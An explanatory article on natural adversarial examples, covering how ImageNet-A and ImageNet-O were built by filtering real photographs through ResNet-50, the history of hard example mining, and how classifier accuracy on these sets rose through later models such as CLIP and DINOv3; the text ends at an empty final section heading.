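# Natural adversarial examples: finding model failures by filtering real data

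## What a natural adversarial example is

A natural adversarial example is a real, unmodified input, usually a photograph or a piece of text, selected because a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Researchers find these inputs by running a model on a large labeled collection and keeping the examples it gets wrong. The resulting sets serve mainly as hard tests for other models. They attract interest because a model can do very well on an ordinary test and still fail on unmodified pictures that most people find easy.

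### Classifiers, accuracy and evaluators

Machine learning uses examples instead of hand-written rules. A programmer who tried to make a computer tell cats from dogs with rules about ears and fur would not get far. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot explain in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* that a learning algorithm analyses many inputs paired with their correct outputs and fits a model to them. The model is a mathematical function with adjustable parameters. Google's image-classification system Inception, for instance, learned from millions of labelled images.

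A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers give each class a number, with the numbers adding up to one, and the class with the largest number is the answer. That number is the classifier's confidence. In an example from OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), the output for a picture is "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat", so the answer is "airplane" and the confidence is 99.9%. Confidence is only another output of the model, so it can be 99.9% even when the answer is wrong.

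Developers measure a classifier on labelled examples held back from training, called the test set. Accuracy is the share of test examples for which f(x) = y, where f(x) is the classifier's answer to input x and y is the reference label, the answer on record for x. Reference labels come from people, or from tags that people attached to their own photographs, and some are wrong.

Test accuracy measures how well a model does on inputs like those in the test set. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, points out that training and test examples normally come from the same source, which tends to contain curated, cleanly presented pictures. People take stranger pictures with their phones. Goodfellow photographed an apple in a mesh bag, and a state-of-the-art vision model tagged it only as "material". His family weren't certain it was an apple either, but they could tell it was fruit,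 and their top guess was apple. When he blurred the image, the model recognised it as still life photography. He concluded that the model could handle this kind of picture, but that the bag was too distracting.

An image classifier is one kind of evaluator, a model whose output people or other programs treat as a judgement of an input. Another is an anomaly detector, which scores how much an input differs from the detector's training data. A reward model scores another model's outputs as people would, and developers use the scores to choose among outputs or to train the other model. A model judge is a language model that grades answers. Each evaluator's judgement can, at least in principle, be compared with a correct one, so people can search for inputs where the two differ.

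### Choosing an input and altering one

When Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in 2013, it referred only to images that they had altered imperceptibly and that a neural network then misclassified. In the best-known case, a small, calculated change to the pixels of a panda photograph causes a classifier to label it "gibbon" with high confidence. To make such an image, called a perturbed adversarial example, an attacker works out which direction of change in the pixels raises the probability of the wrong class, then alters the image slightly in that direction.

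In the 2017 OpenAI article, Ian Goodfellow and five co-authors defined an adversarial example more broadly, as any input which "an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Goodfellow, who coined the term while helping to write Szegedy's paper, said explicitly a year later that an adversarial example needs no perturbation. He counted the apple in the mesh bag as one because he had gone looking for a strange setting that would fool the model.

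Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, adopt the same definition, under which an input is adversarial because of who supplied it rather than any special property it has. They also classify attackers by how much freedom they have. The most restricted attacker receives a random input and may change it only in ways that no person could detect. Less restricted attackers may supply any input that looks real, or any input with some required content, such as a cat. These attackers can use an existing photograph of a cat without altering it. Goodfellow describes a very simple version, the "test set attack", in which an attacker finds one input that the system gets wrong and sends it repeatedly.

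The 2017 definition fits natural examples a little loosely. "Designed" describes a doctored image of a panda better than a holiday photo that someone uploaded years ago with no thought of classifiers. With natural examples, the intention belongs to whoever searched the collection. Goodfellow's definition also deliberately includes inputs that were meant to cause a mistake but failed, because otherwise every model would have a 100% error rate on adversarial examples by definition. A natural adversarial example, however, must have caused a mistake at least once, in the model that the researchers used to find it. That model's accuracy on the finished set is therefore zero by construction, so only other models' scores are informative.

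### The filtering procedure

In its general form the procedure has four steps.

1. Gather a candidate pool of inputs, each with a reference label.
2. Run a filter model over the pool. Many papers call this the adversary model.
3. Keep the inputs on which the filter model's answer differs from the reference label.
4. Have people check what is left and throw out inputs with wrong labels, with several defensible answers, or with content that nobody can make out.

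For a pool P and a filter model f, the third step keeps the set S = {(x, y) in P : f(x) ≠ y}. The yield is the size of S divided by the size of P.

The final human check matters because the filter raises the proportion of mislabelled photographs. In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 photographs, 2% have a wrong reference label and the classifier misclassifies 5%. Of the 9,800 correctly labelled photographs, 490 pass the filter. Nearly all of the 200 mislabelled ones also pass, because a classifier that gets the picture right will disagree with the wrong label. Mislabelled photographs therefore rise from 2% of the pool to about 29% of what remains.

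Collections differ in the pool, the filter model, the strictness of the rule and the human check. The pool limits which failures can turn up, and it has to be big. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-A, the best-known set of this kind, from photographs on public websites, because the test set of ImageNet, the field's standard collection of labelled images, was so small that filtering it would have left some classes with no pictures. The set records the weaknesses of whichever model is used as the filter. The loosest rule keeps every input for which the filter model's prediction differs from the label. A stricter rule also removes near misses by discarding any input for which the filter model gave the correct class a fair amount of confidence. The human check ranges from a quick look by paid crowdworkers to months of sorting by graduate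 students.

### How much searching each method contains

Methods for collecting inputs that models fail on differ in how much searching they involve. Selecting scraped photographs involves the least, because researchers simply run a filter model on existing pictures and keep the ones it gets wrong.

Language researchers remove easy items from existing datasets with algorithms such as AFLite, which repeatedly trains simple models on parts of a dataset and removes the items that those models predict well. Hendrycks and colleagues note that filtering in language research removes only the easiest items, whereas they kept only the hardest and also dropped those of medium difficulty.

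Designers can extend the pool at will when a program writes the wrong answers. The program writes many false answers to a multiple-choice question, and the designers keep those that the filter model fails to tell from the true one. If too few survive, the program writes more. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, cite an early, related method from 2012, in which Zweig and Burges used simple statistical language models to suggest wrong answers for a fill-in-the-blank task.

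The search for failures is most intensive when people write new inputs while watching a live model's answers. Kaushik and colleagues call this adversarial data collection, and it is also known as model-in-the-loop collection. A writer tries a question and, if the model answers correctly, rewords it and tries again, often earning a cash bonus for each question the model gets wrong. Three rounds of this work produced Adversarial NLI, a dataset about whether one statement follows from another.

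Only the scraped photographs and the pruned datasets come from selection alone, which affects what a failure is evidence of. A scraped photograph would have existed even if no one had built the filter model. Similar photographs probably exist too, and the model may well encounter them in use. A question that someone has reworded six times against one model may have its final form only because of that model's weakness. The weakness is real in both cases, but the reworded question is poorer evidence of how often ordinary users would encounter it. Gilmer and colleagues treat the whole subject as an instance of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. On this view, the methods differ in how much they optimise for the same measure.

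### Hard examples before the name

The practice of keeping a model's mistakes goes back at least to face detection research in the early 1990s. In *Example-based Learning for View-based Human Face Detection*, Sung and Poggio (1994) trained a classifier to decide whether a small square window contained a face, and applied it at every position and scale in a picture. They could use all the face pictures they had. Non-faces were harder to choose, because almost every window in every picture is one, and no computer of the time could train on them all. In their "boot-strap" strategy, they first trained the classifier with a small set of non-faces. They then ran it on more images, added its false alarms to the training set as new non-faces, and trained it again.

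Sung (1996), in *Learning and Example Selection for Object and Pattern Detection*, compared bootstrapping with random selection of training examples. Sung trained two detectors on the same 4,150 faces and on roughly 40,000 non-faces each. One detector's non-faces included about 6,000 from the second round of bootstrapping, while the other's were all chosen at random. In a small test on 23 cluttered images containing 147 faces, the bootstrapped detector raised 13 false alarms and the other raised 44. The bootstrapped detector also missed more faces, 23 against 15, which Sung attributed to using bootstrapping to select only non-faces. Sung acknowledged that the method assumes the examples a classifier gets wrong are the most useful ones to learn from, which may not always be true.

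The technique spread anyway. *Neural Network-Based Face Detection* (Rowley, Baluja and Kanade, 1996) used it to avoid picking non-faces by hand, and *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part-Based Models* (Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues) made "data-mining hard negative examples" part of a leading general object detector. According to *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (2016), most successful object detectors up to then had relied on some form of it. By then it was usually called hard negative mining, or hard example mining when it draws on every class and not just a "negative" one.

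Those researchers wanted mistakes as training material, whereas Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine* (2011), wanted to know what the mistakes were. They studied a firm that screens web pages for hate speech so that advertisements do not appear beside it. Fewer than one page in a thousand contains any. Suppose the classifier errs on 5% of hateful pages and 5% of harmless ones. A random sample of 20,000 pages then holds about 20 hateful pages, of which the classifier misses one, and an inspector looking for that page will also go through about 1,000 false alarms. Inspecting the pages on which the classifier is least confident, a common shortcut, finds near misses but overlooks errors made with full confidence. Attenberg and colleagues call these confident errors "unknown unknowns", a phrase that Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* later used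 in the same sense.

The researchers turned the search into a paid game in which crowdworkers submitted the addresses of web pages that they expected the classifier to get wrong, and trusted judges checked the claims. In the first version, workers waited minutes or hours for a verdict and could not tell how they were doing, so the researchers had the classifier answer at once. Workers then sent in harmless pages that it flagged as hateful, which are much easier to find than hateful pages that it missed. Some also submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier's correct answers were wrong. The final version separated the two kinds of error and increased the bonus with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, up to 50 cents when it was nearly certain.

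For comparison, the researchers had people inspect a sample of pages spread evenly across confidence levels. The hate-speech classifier was wrong on 9% of that sample and 27% of the pages from the game. A second classifier, which detected adult content, was wrong on 16% and just over 25%. Error rates on the web at large were far lower. The severity of the game's errors is perhaps more telling than their number. In a quarter of them, the classifier had rated an offensive page harmless with 100% confidence. The errors also had some pattern, since a new model could learn to sort the game's pages fairly well, which would be unlikely if they were unrelated oddities. But that model did badly on the errors from the even sample, and a model trained on that sample did badly on the game's, so the two searches had found different failures.

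Beat the Machine is hard to classify by amount of search. Participants found existing pages rather than writing new ones, so the pages fit the description of natural adversarial examples. But the participants searched the entire web and had live feedback to guide them.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave the term its present sense in 2019. The first version of their paper introduced its images as "natural adversarial examples", while a later version kept the title but mostly called them "adversarially filtered". The change has some justification, because the newer term indicates that someone selected the images using a model's mistakes, whereas "natural" describes where they came from. Both terms are still in use. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of models that process images and text together, uses both for ImageNet-A, and *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues,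 2025) applies "natural adversarial" to medical images.

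## How ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O were built

Hendrycks and colleagues published two sets of photographs, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O, as natural adversarial examples. The filter model for both was ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image classifier, trained on ImageNet-1K, the standard 1,000-class portion of ImageNet. ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs of things from those classes, such as dragonflies and candles, that the filter model misclassified. ImageNet-O has 2,000 photographs of things that belong to none of the classes but that the model still labelled with high confidence.

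### Choosing classes and collecting photographs

The researchers first chose 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes so that confusing any two of them would be an egregious error. Many of the 1,000 classes are closely related, and plenty of people would mistake a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier, but calling a Persian cat a candle is clearly wrong. The researchers also avoided rare classes such as "snow leopard", products that had changed a lot since 2012 such as the iPod, abstract classes such as "spiral", and classes such as "valley" that mostly appear in the background. Finally, they avoided including classes that often appear in the same picture, such as "bee" and "bee house", because a classifier could correctly name something in the picture and still be marked wrong.

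Using 200 classes also makes the test easier for the classifier, because it has fewer wrong answers to choose from. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, applied the ImageNet-A rule to ordinary ImageNet pictures and found that fewer pictures passed the filter with the shorter list of answers, while the share of wrong labels among those that did was no higher.

The photographs came from iNaturalist, where people post and identify pictures of wildlife, from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and from the search engine DuckDuckGo. The researchers found pictures of each class through the labels and tags that users had added. In the first version of their paper, they said they preferred tags to search results because search engines rank images with neural networks of the same broad type as ResNet-50, so a search may never return a picture that such networks can't recognise. The final version lists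 DuckDuckGo as a source, so they probably didn't avoid this problem entirely.

For the dragonfly class, which the researchers used as their worked example, they downloaded 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist.

### Filtering with two networks

The researchers filtered the photographs with two versions of ResNet-50. They trained one further on the 200 classes and left the other unchanged, ignoring its outputs for the remaining 800 classes. The two were about equally accurate on ordinary pictures. The researchers kept a photograph only if both networks got it wrong, which removed some of the pictures that one network misclassified through an accident of its training. It did not remove errors caused by weaknesses the networks share, and they probably share many because they have the same design and learned from the same images.

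Each network also classified ten crops of every photograph. Ten-crop evaluation uses five square patches of a picture, each 224 pixels wide, and their mirror images (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023, *ImageNet-Hard*). The researchers discarded a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly. This removed pictures that a network got wrong only because the usual crop cut off part of the object.

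However, the ten crops are all quite similar, and none is a close-up. Software normally resizes a picture until its shorter side is 256 pixels before cutting out the crops, so each crop of a square picture contains about three-quarters of it. Taesiri and colleagues found that enlarging the ImageNet-A pictures and keeping the centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. They also tried 36 combinations of zoom and position, selected as the most useful, and ResNet-50 was right on at least one of them for 55.68% of the pictures. Random guessing among 200 classes would be right for 18% of the pictures with that many attempts. Much of ImageNet-A therefore consists of objects that ResNet-50 can recognise when they fill more of the frame.

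The researchers then removed any photograph for which either network gave the true class more than 15% confidence. This rule doesn't require a confident mistake, though many ImageNet-A pictures do produce highly confident ones. For example, a picture of a lynx would stay if both networks gave 12% to "lynx" and 14% to "Persian cat", their top prediction.

Filtering with the networks reduced the 81,413 dragonfly photographs to 8,925.

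### The shortlist and the choice by hand

Some confusions, such as the one between Persian cats and lynxes, were far more common than others and would have filled much of the set without a limit. To get a wide variety of mistakes, the researchers made a shortlist in which each confusion appeared at most 15 times. This cut the number of dragonfly pictures from 8,925 to 1,452. If the limit applied separately to each wrong answer, the networks must have mistaken dragonflies for at least 97 different things, because 96 wrong answers would allow only 1,440 pictures.

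The limit also means that ImageNet-A can't show how common each mistake is. If ResNet-50 had mistaken 3,000 dragonflies for mantises, the shortlist would contain 15 of those pictures, the same number as for a mistake it had made only 15 times.

Finally, the researchers went through the shortlist by hand and picked good-quality pictures that had a valid label and showed only one of the classes. They picked 80 dragonfly pictures, about one in a thousand of those they had downloaded, and reported that they could have picked hundreds more. Because the total depends on how much sorting they chose to do, it doesn't measure ResNet-50's failure rate. It is still more than twice the final set's average of 37.5 pictures per class.

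### How far the pictures differ from ordinary ones

Hendrycks and colleagues checked whether the result differed from ordinary ImageNet pictures by calculating the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of images. A program runs both sets through the Inception network and records the values of an inner layer, which describe each picture's visual features. It then compares the average and the spread of those values:

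FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the two sets, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are their covariance matrices, which describe how the features vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Two sets with the same averages and covariances have a distance of zero.

The distance between ImageNet's own validation and test sets is about 1. ImageNet-A is about 50 from either of them, so the shift is large. The filter is one possible cause, but pictures from iNaturalist and Flickr may differ from ImageNet's even before filtering, and the mix of classes is different too. A comparison with unfiltered pictures from the same websites would show how much of the distance comes from the filter.

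A large shift would be less interesting if people couldn't recognise the pictures either. The researchers estimated that their graduate students could classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) reports lower scores of 79.5% and 76.7% from a more formal test of two annotators, although it used ImageNet-A-Plus, a set derived from ImageNet-A. The annotators, who had never seen either set, studied three training pictures for each of the 200 classes and could look back at them during the test. They had to score at least 90% on ordinary pictures before starting.

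The annotators had just learned 200 classes, some of them obscure, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the gap. Guo also estimates that about 10% of ImageNet-A's labels are wrong, in which case a person who named every object correctly would score only about 90%. People can probably recognise most of the pictures, but some seem to be hard for people too.

### The kinds of mistake

Many of the mistakes Hendrycks and colleagues saw in the set seem to come from the background. Photographs of nails often have wood behind them, and a classifier that learns to associate whole pictures with a class may treat wood as a sign of nails. Classifiers also label pictures of hummingbird feeders "hummingbird" when no bird is there. The researchers found similar links between snow and shovels, between dumpsters and garbage trucks, and between leafy branches and capuchin monkeys.

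Colour and texture appear to cause other mistakes. ResNet-50 classified one dragonfly as a banana, presumably because of a yellow shovel nearby. The model can also give a confident answer when an object's defining parts are missing. It labelled a candle as a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, though the picture contained no pumpkin or carved face.

In another group of mistakes, the classifier seems to have learned a pattern that is too general. Thick vertical and horizontal bars often produce the answer "rocking chair", many thin lines produce "harvestman" (a long-legged relative of spiders), and a shadow on the ground produces "sundial". The researchers also put cars misclassified as limousines in this group. That example is weaker because the 200 classes include neither cars nor vans, so "limousine" may be the nearest answer available.

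A smaller share of the pictures are naturally distorted by fog, poor focus, a frame around the image or plants in front of the subject. Classifiers were already known to do badly on distorted pictures, so these failures are less surprising.

The most peculiar case is a swimming American alligator. When the researchers ran the classifier on different frames of the same animal, its prediction changed between unrelated classes. Its predictions for other images of the alligator included "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". A fixed association, such as the one between wood and nails, would produce the same wrong answer as long as the background stayed the same, but here small changes in the scene changed the answer completely. If this is common, whether a given photograph ends up in ImageNet-A depends partly on the exact moment it was taken.

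These explanations are plausible, but they come mostly from looking at pictures after the filter had selected them. The list doesn't give the number of pictures of each type, and one picture can easily fit two types. Removing the yellow shovel and checking whether the answer changed would test the banana explanation more directly. The zoom results provide some evidence of this kind for backgrounds, since enlarging the centre of a picture removes much of what surrounds the object. But it also makes the object bigger, so either change may explain the improvement.

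### ImageNet-O

ImageNet-A tests whether a classifier can name something it should know. ImageNet-O tests what it does with something it has no name for. An ordinary classifier has to pick one of its classes for every picture, even if none fits, and the most it can do is pick one with low confidence. This gives a simple anomaly detector. For each picture x, the anomaly score is

s(x) = −max p(k | x),

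where p(k | x) is the confidence in class k and the maximum is over all the classes. The lower the classifier's highest confidence, the more anomalous the picture.

Hendrycks and colleagues looked for pictures on which this detector fails. They started with the full ImageNet collection of more than 20,000 classes and removed the 1,000 in ImageNet-1K. They ran a ResNet-50 on the remaining pictures, kept those it assigned to one of its own classes with high confidence, and then selected good examples by hand. They again used 200 classes to define what counted as normal, but not the same 200 as for ImageNet-A. The anomalous classes include "photosphere", the visible surface of the sun, and "verdigris", the green coating on old copper. The full ImageNet collection was a convenient source because its creators had gathered its pictures in the same way as those in ImageNet-1K, so a detector can't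 succeed just by noticing a different style of photograph.

ImageNet-O is a closer model than ImageNet-A of an evaluator that gives undeserved high scores. A classifier fails on an ImageNet-A picture by not choosing the true class from its list, but no class on the list is right for an ImageNet-O picture, so high confidence in any of them is a mistake. Unlike with ImageNet-A, the researchers chose the ImageNet-O pictures because they scored highly. Someone could similarly search for outputs that a reward model scores highly and then check whether they are any good.

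### Scores on ImageNet-O

To test a detector, the researchers mixed the 2,000 anomalies with 10,000 ordinary validation pictures, 50 for each of the 200 normal classes, and ranked them all by anomaly score. If a detector flags every picture that scores above some threshold, precision is the share of flagged pictures that are anomalies, and recall is the share of anomalies that are flagged. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually flags more ordinary pictures, which reduces precision. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall, and it is 100% for a perfect detector.

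Of the 12,000 pictures, 2,000 are anomalies, so if a detector assigned scores at random, about one flagged picture in six would be an anomaly at any threshold. Its area under the precision-recall curve would be about 16.7%. The lowest possible area is 1 − 5 ln(6/5), or about 8.8%, which a detector would get if it ranked every anomaly behind every ordinary picture.

Hendrycks and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, slightly worse than chance, so its confidence was useless for separating these anomalies from ordinary pictures. Larger networks did only a little better. ResNet-152, which has three times as many layers, scored 18.0%, and the best of the roughly two dozen models, a newer design called DeiT-base, scored 24.8%. A ResNet-50 with an extra output trained to estimate its own confidence had the lowest score, 14.3%.

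ResNet-50's score is low by construction, because it was the filter model. In *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) objected that ImageNet-O is strongly biased against ResNet-50 and against using its highest confidence as the score. ResNet-50 did worst of the 525 classifiers they tested on it, in many cases by a wide margin.

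Some ImageNet-O pictures also contain objects from the ImageNet-1K classes, which the set is meant to exclude. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected a random sample of 400 and found such objects in 20.2%, leaving out the unclear cases. The classifier's confidence in those pictures may have been justified. Some of these errors arise because classes in the full ImageNet collection overlap. Removing the class "cucumber" doesn't remove "pickle", and Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) point out in *ImageNet-OOD* that ImageNet-O counts "pastry dough" as an anomaly although "dough" is one of the 1,000 classes. Other pictures have an object from one of those classes somewhere in the scene. Better classifiers are more likely to recognise such objects, so the errors can lower their scores.

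Detectors have improved considerably since 2021. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) combined eight classifiers with 21 anomaly-scoring methods. They set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of ordinary pictures, then measured how many anomalies it also accepted. With the best method for each classifier, ResNet-50 wrongly accepted 69.2% of ImageNet-O, while EVA02-L, a much stronger network, accepted 18.0%. On a sample from which Bitterwolf and colleagues had removed pictures containing familiar objects, the share EVA02-L accepted fell to 12.3%.

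Some of that improvement may come from EVA02-L's training data. Before its final training on the 1,000 classes, the network trained on the full ImageNet collection with labels. ImageNet-O's pictures come from that collection, so EVA02-L may well have learned to label many of the "unknown" objects. DINOv3-7B, a far larger network whose main training used no labels, accepted 30.6%.

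## How accuracy on ImageNet-A rose, and why

Classifiers have improved even more on ImageNet-A than anomaly detectors have on ImageNet-O. In 2021 the best classifier that Hendrycks and colleagues tested got 28.2% of the pictures right. By 2025 several models scored above 90%, roughly the accuracy the researchers had estimated for people.

### The original experiments

The images in ImageNet-A were chosen because the filter networks misclassified them, so Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch as a baseline, and it scored 2.17%. Random guessing would get 0.5%, and ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% on standard ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes. The researchers then tried methods meant to make classifiers more reliable, as well as extra training data and different network designs.

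| Network | Change from the baseline | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 2.17% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial training | 1.68% |
| ResNet-50 | Training pictures with textures taken from artworks | 2.30% |
| ResNet-50 | Mixup, which blends pairs of training pictures | 6.6% |
| ResNet-50 | CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another | 7.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Earlier training on Places365, a collection of scenes | 1.56% |
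| ResNet-50 | Earlier training on ImageNet-21K, with ten times as many pictures | 11.41% |
| ResNet-152 | Three times as many layers | 6.1% |
| Res2Net-50 | Redesigned layers | 14.59% |
| Res2Net-152 | Redesigned layers, and three times as many | 22.4% |
| DeiT-small | A transformer instead of a ResNet | 19.0% |
| DeiT-base | A larger transformer | 28.2% |

In adversarial training, a program alters each training picture slightly to fool the network, and the network learns to classify the altered picture correctly. This protects a classifier against small perturbations, but it slightly lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A, where the network got about 37 fewer of the 7,500 photographs right. Other ways of varying the training pictures did better, but even CutMix, the best of them, raised accuracy by only about five percentage points.

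Training on ImageNet-A didn't help either. The researchers trained the baseline network further on 80% of the set and tested it on the remaining 20%. It got fewer than 2% of those pictures right, and the true class was among its top five answers for fewer than 5%. One possible reason is that 80% of the set is only 6,000 pictures, or about 30 per class. Another is that the shortlist was limited to 15 pictures per confusion, which removed much of the repetition a network could learn from.

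New designs made more difference. A ResNet combines information from small areas of a picture, layer by layer, whereas a transformer can relate any part of the picture to any other from the first layer. DeiT-small, a transformer, has about as many parameters as Res2Net-50 and scored 4.4 points higher. However, its training included Mixup, which had added about four points to a ResNet-50, so the transformer design may explain little of the difference.

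Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that better network designs were more promising than more data, but they had only tried ten times as much data, and others had already used more. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* cites a 2020 score of 83.7% for EfficientNet-L2, a much larger network that also learned from pictures outside ImageNet. The smaller EfficientNet-B7 scored 38.09% when trained on ImageNet alone. AdvProp, a form of adversarial training that uses perturbed pictures as additional examples, raised its score to 44.7%.

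### Learning from far more pictures

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from pictures on the internet and the text that came with them. It has an image network and a text network that each turn their input into a list of numbers. Training makes the numbers for a picture similar to those for its own caption and different from those for other captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares its numbers with those for a sentence about each class, such as "a photo of a candle", and picks the closest match. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled training pictures of the classes.

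Taesiri and colleagues found that a large CLIP model reached 71.28% accuracy on ImageNet-A, while a smaller transformer trained on ImageNet reached 9.64%.

Image encoders can also score well on ImageNet-A without learning from captions. *DINOv2* (2023) presents a family of image encoders, networks that turn pictures into numbers, trained on 142 million pictures without any text. The researchers tested each encoder by leaving it unchanged and training a linear classifier on its output, using ImageNet's labels. On ImageNet-A, the smallest encoder scored 33.5% and the largest 75.9%. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, scored 63.8% in the same test.

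*Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported a zero-shot accuracy of 92.6% for its largest model, which was trained on 5.4 billion captioned images, nearly 400 times as many as ImageNet-21K contains. It also listed 90.5% for SigLIP 2, a similar model from Google, and 90.2% for CoCa, a model from 2022. CoCa had therefore matched the human estimate about a year after the final version of the ImageNet-A paper.

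Models trained without captions have nearly caught up. *DINOv3* (2025) gives 86.9% for its largest encoder with a linear classifier on top. In the same test, Perception Encoder scored 89.0% and SigLIP 2 scored 84.6%, both lower than their zero-shot results. This may be because the linear classifier learns from ImageNet's own pictures and picks up some of the old associations, such as the one between wood and nails. That is only a guess, because the tests also differed in other ways.

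Perception Encoder's score of 92.6% doesn't establish that it recognises these objects better than people do. The human figure was a rough estimate, and if Guo is right that about 10% of the labels are wrong, Perception Encoder must agree with some of the wrong ones. ImageNet-A's pictures come from public websites, so this could happen if the model's training data included the same photographs with the same mistaken tags. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* warns of this kind of leak for any training data from the internet. Alternatively, Guo's estimate may be too high.

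### Size, data, training and resolution

Many things changed between ResNet-50 and Perception Encoder, and no experiment separates all their effects. Size matters, since DINOv2's accuracy more than doubled from its smallest version to its largest. But a large encoder also needs enough data. MAE, a very large encoder trained only on ImageNet, scored 10.2% in the DINOv2 test, less than a third of the smallest DINOv2 encoder's score.

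The training method matters too. Web-DINO has seven billion parameters, like DINOv3, but scored 71.6% in the *DINOv3* comparison, about 15 points less. Bolya and colleagues improved a CLIP model step by step while keeping the pictures and the amount of computation fixed. Using larger pictures at the end of training added 0.5 points on ordinary ImageNet pictures and 1.4 points on the average of six tests that included ImageNet-A.

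Larger pictures can help, probably most when the object is small. The largest DINOv2 encoder scored 75.9% on pictures 224 pixels wide and, in the DINOv3 paper, 81.7% on pictures 448 pixels wide. The two tests used separately trained linear classifiers, which may explain some of the 5.8-point difference, but that difference is as large as the gain from many of the methods in the original experiments.

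The April 2026 audit *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* compared 22 models that process images and text, and found SigLIP 2 the most reliable overall. It also included "robust" versions of CLIP, which were trained further to resist small perturbations. These scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A, substantially below ordinary CLIP. The ResNet-50 with adversarial training had also lost accuracy, but less.

The auditors also made heat maps of the regions that most affected each model's answer. In cluttered ImageNet-A pictures, CLIP's maps spread over much of the scene, while SigLIP 2's stayed closer to the object. They also switched off CLIP's attention heads one at a time. These heads control how the model combines information from different places in the picture. They found no particular heads behind the ImageNet-A failures, so removing individual heads is unlikely to fix them.

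### How much the background and the object's size explain

The rise in accuracy doesn't by itself show why the older classifiers failed. Hendrycks and colleagues had suspected misleading backgrounds, among other causes. Xiao Li and colleagues tested the role of backgrounds in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* by removing them.

The researchers first made heat maps for 100 random ImageNet-A pictures, showing which regions most affected the answers of a classifier similar to ResNet-50. In about 70% of the pictures the classifier got wrong, the region that most affected its answer did not overlap the object. Ten volunteers then drew a box around the object in every ImageNet-A picture except 127 that showed several classes or that they could not recognise. Cropping the pictures to these boxes raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0% to 25.17%.

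Software then enlarges the crop to fill the network's input, so the researchers also tested ResNet-50 on the cropped objects at roughly their original size, and it scored 16.94%. Removing the background therefore accounts for about 17 points of the improvement and enlarging the object for about eight.

This split depends on the order of the steps. When the researchers enlarged whole pictures with their backgrounds, ResNet-50 reached only 3.91%, even after some extra training at the larger size. Enlargement seems to help much more once the background is gone. It also helps small objects most. For 868 pictures where the object's longer side was at most an eighth of the frame, doubling the size of the crop raised accuracy from 7.6% to 27.5%.

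Even with a close crop, ResNet-50 got three-quarters of the pictures wrong. Taesiri and colleagues' test with 36 crops gives a more generous estimate, with just over half of the pictures recognised. But it counts a picture as recognised if any crop gives the right answer, and choosing that crop requires already knowing the answer. With all 324 crops, the figure was 66.68%, but 324 guesses are enough to name all 200 classes, so this is weaker evidence of recognition than it seems.

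Taesiri and colleagues also tested a method that doesn't need the correct label. For each picture, it takes 16 random crops and adjusts the network until its predictions for them are confident and agree. The adjusted network then classifies the original picture. This raised the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 0% to only 1.31%. ResNet-50 can often classify some crop of a picture correctly, but much of the problem is finding that crop.

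The objects in ImageNet-A also tend to be in the middle of the image. Taesiri and colleagues compared crops from nine positions, allowing several levels of zoom at each. The central position beat the worst one by about 25 points on ImageNet-A, but by only one to five points on most of the other datasets. Zooming in on the centre can therefore raise accuracy on ImageNet-A with no change to the network, and it took one ImageNet-trained transformer from 9.64% to 24.69%. It helped every ImageNet-trained classifier in the study but not CLIP, which seems to need some of the surroundings.

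Li and colleagues built ImageNet-A-Plus to study the errors that remain after controlling for background and object size. They removed pictures with very small objects and kept only those that ResNet-50 still misclassified after cropping. They then cropped each of the remaining 3,286 pictures so that the object filled about as much of the frame as in ordinary ImageNet pictures.

The best classifier tested, EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp, scored 49.57% on these pictures, at least 27 points below each of the two human annotators. Many of the remaining mistakes seem to involve an unusual-looking object or something in front of the object. For example, ResNet-50 mistook an oddly shaped red fox for a flamingo and a monarch butterfly behind gauze for an apron. Classifiers also did worse on the pictures that the annotators found difficult, so some of these objects are hard to recognise.

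For ResNet-50, the background and the object's size explain at least a quarter of the failures and perhaps half. The evidence is weaker for newer models. Zooming in on the centre didn't help CLIP, although CLIP classified at least one of the 36 crops correctly for 97.16% of the pictures.

### New searches with newer models

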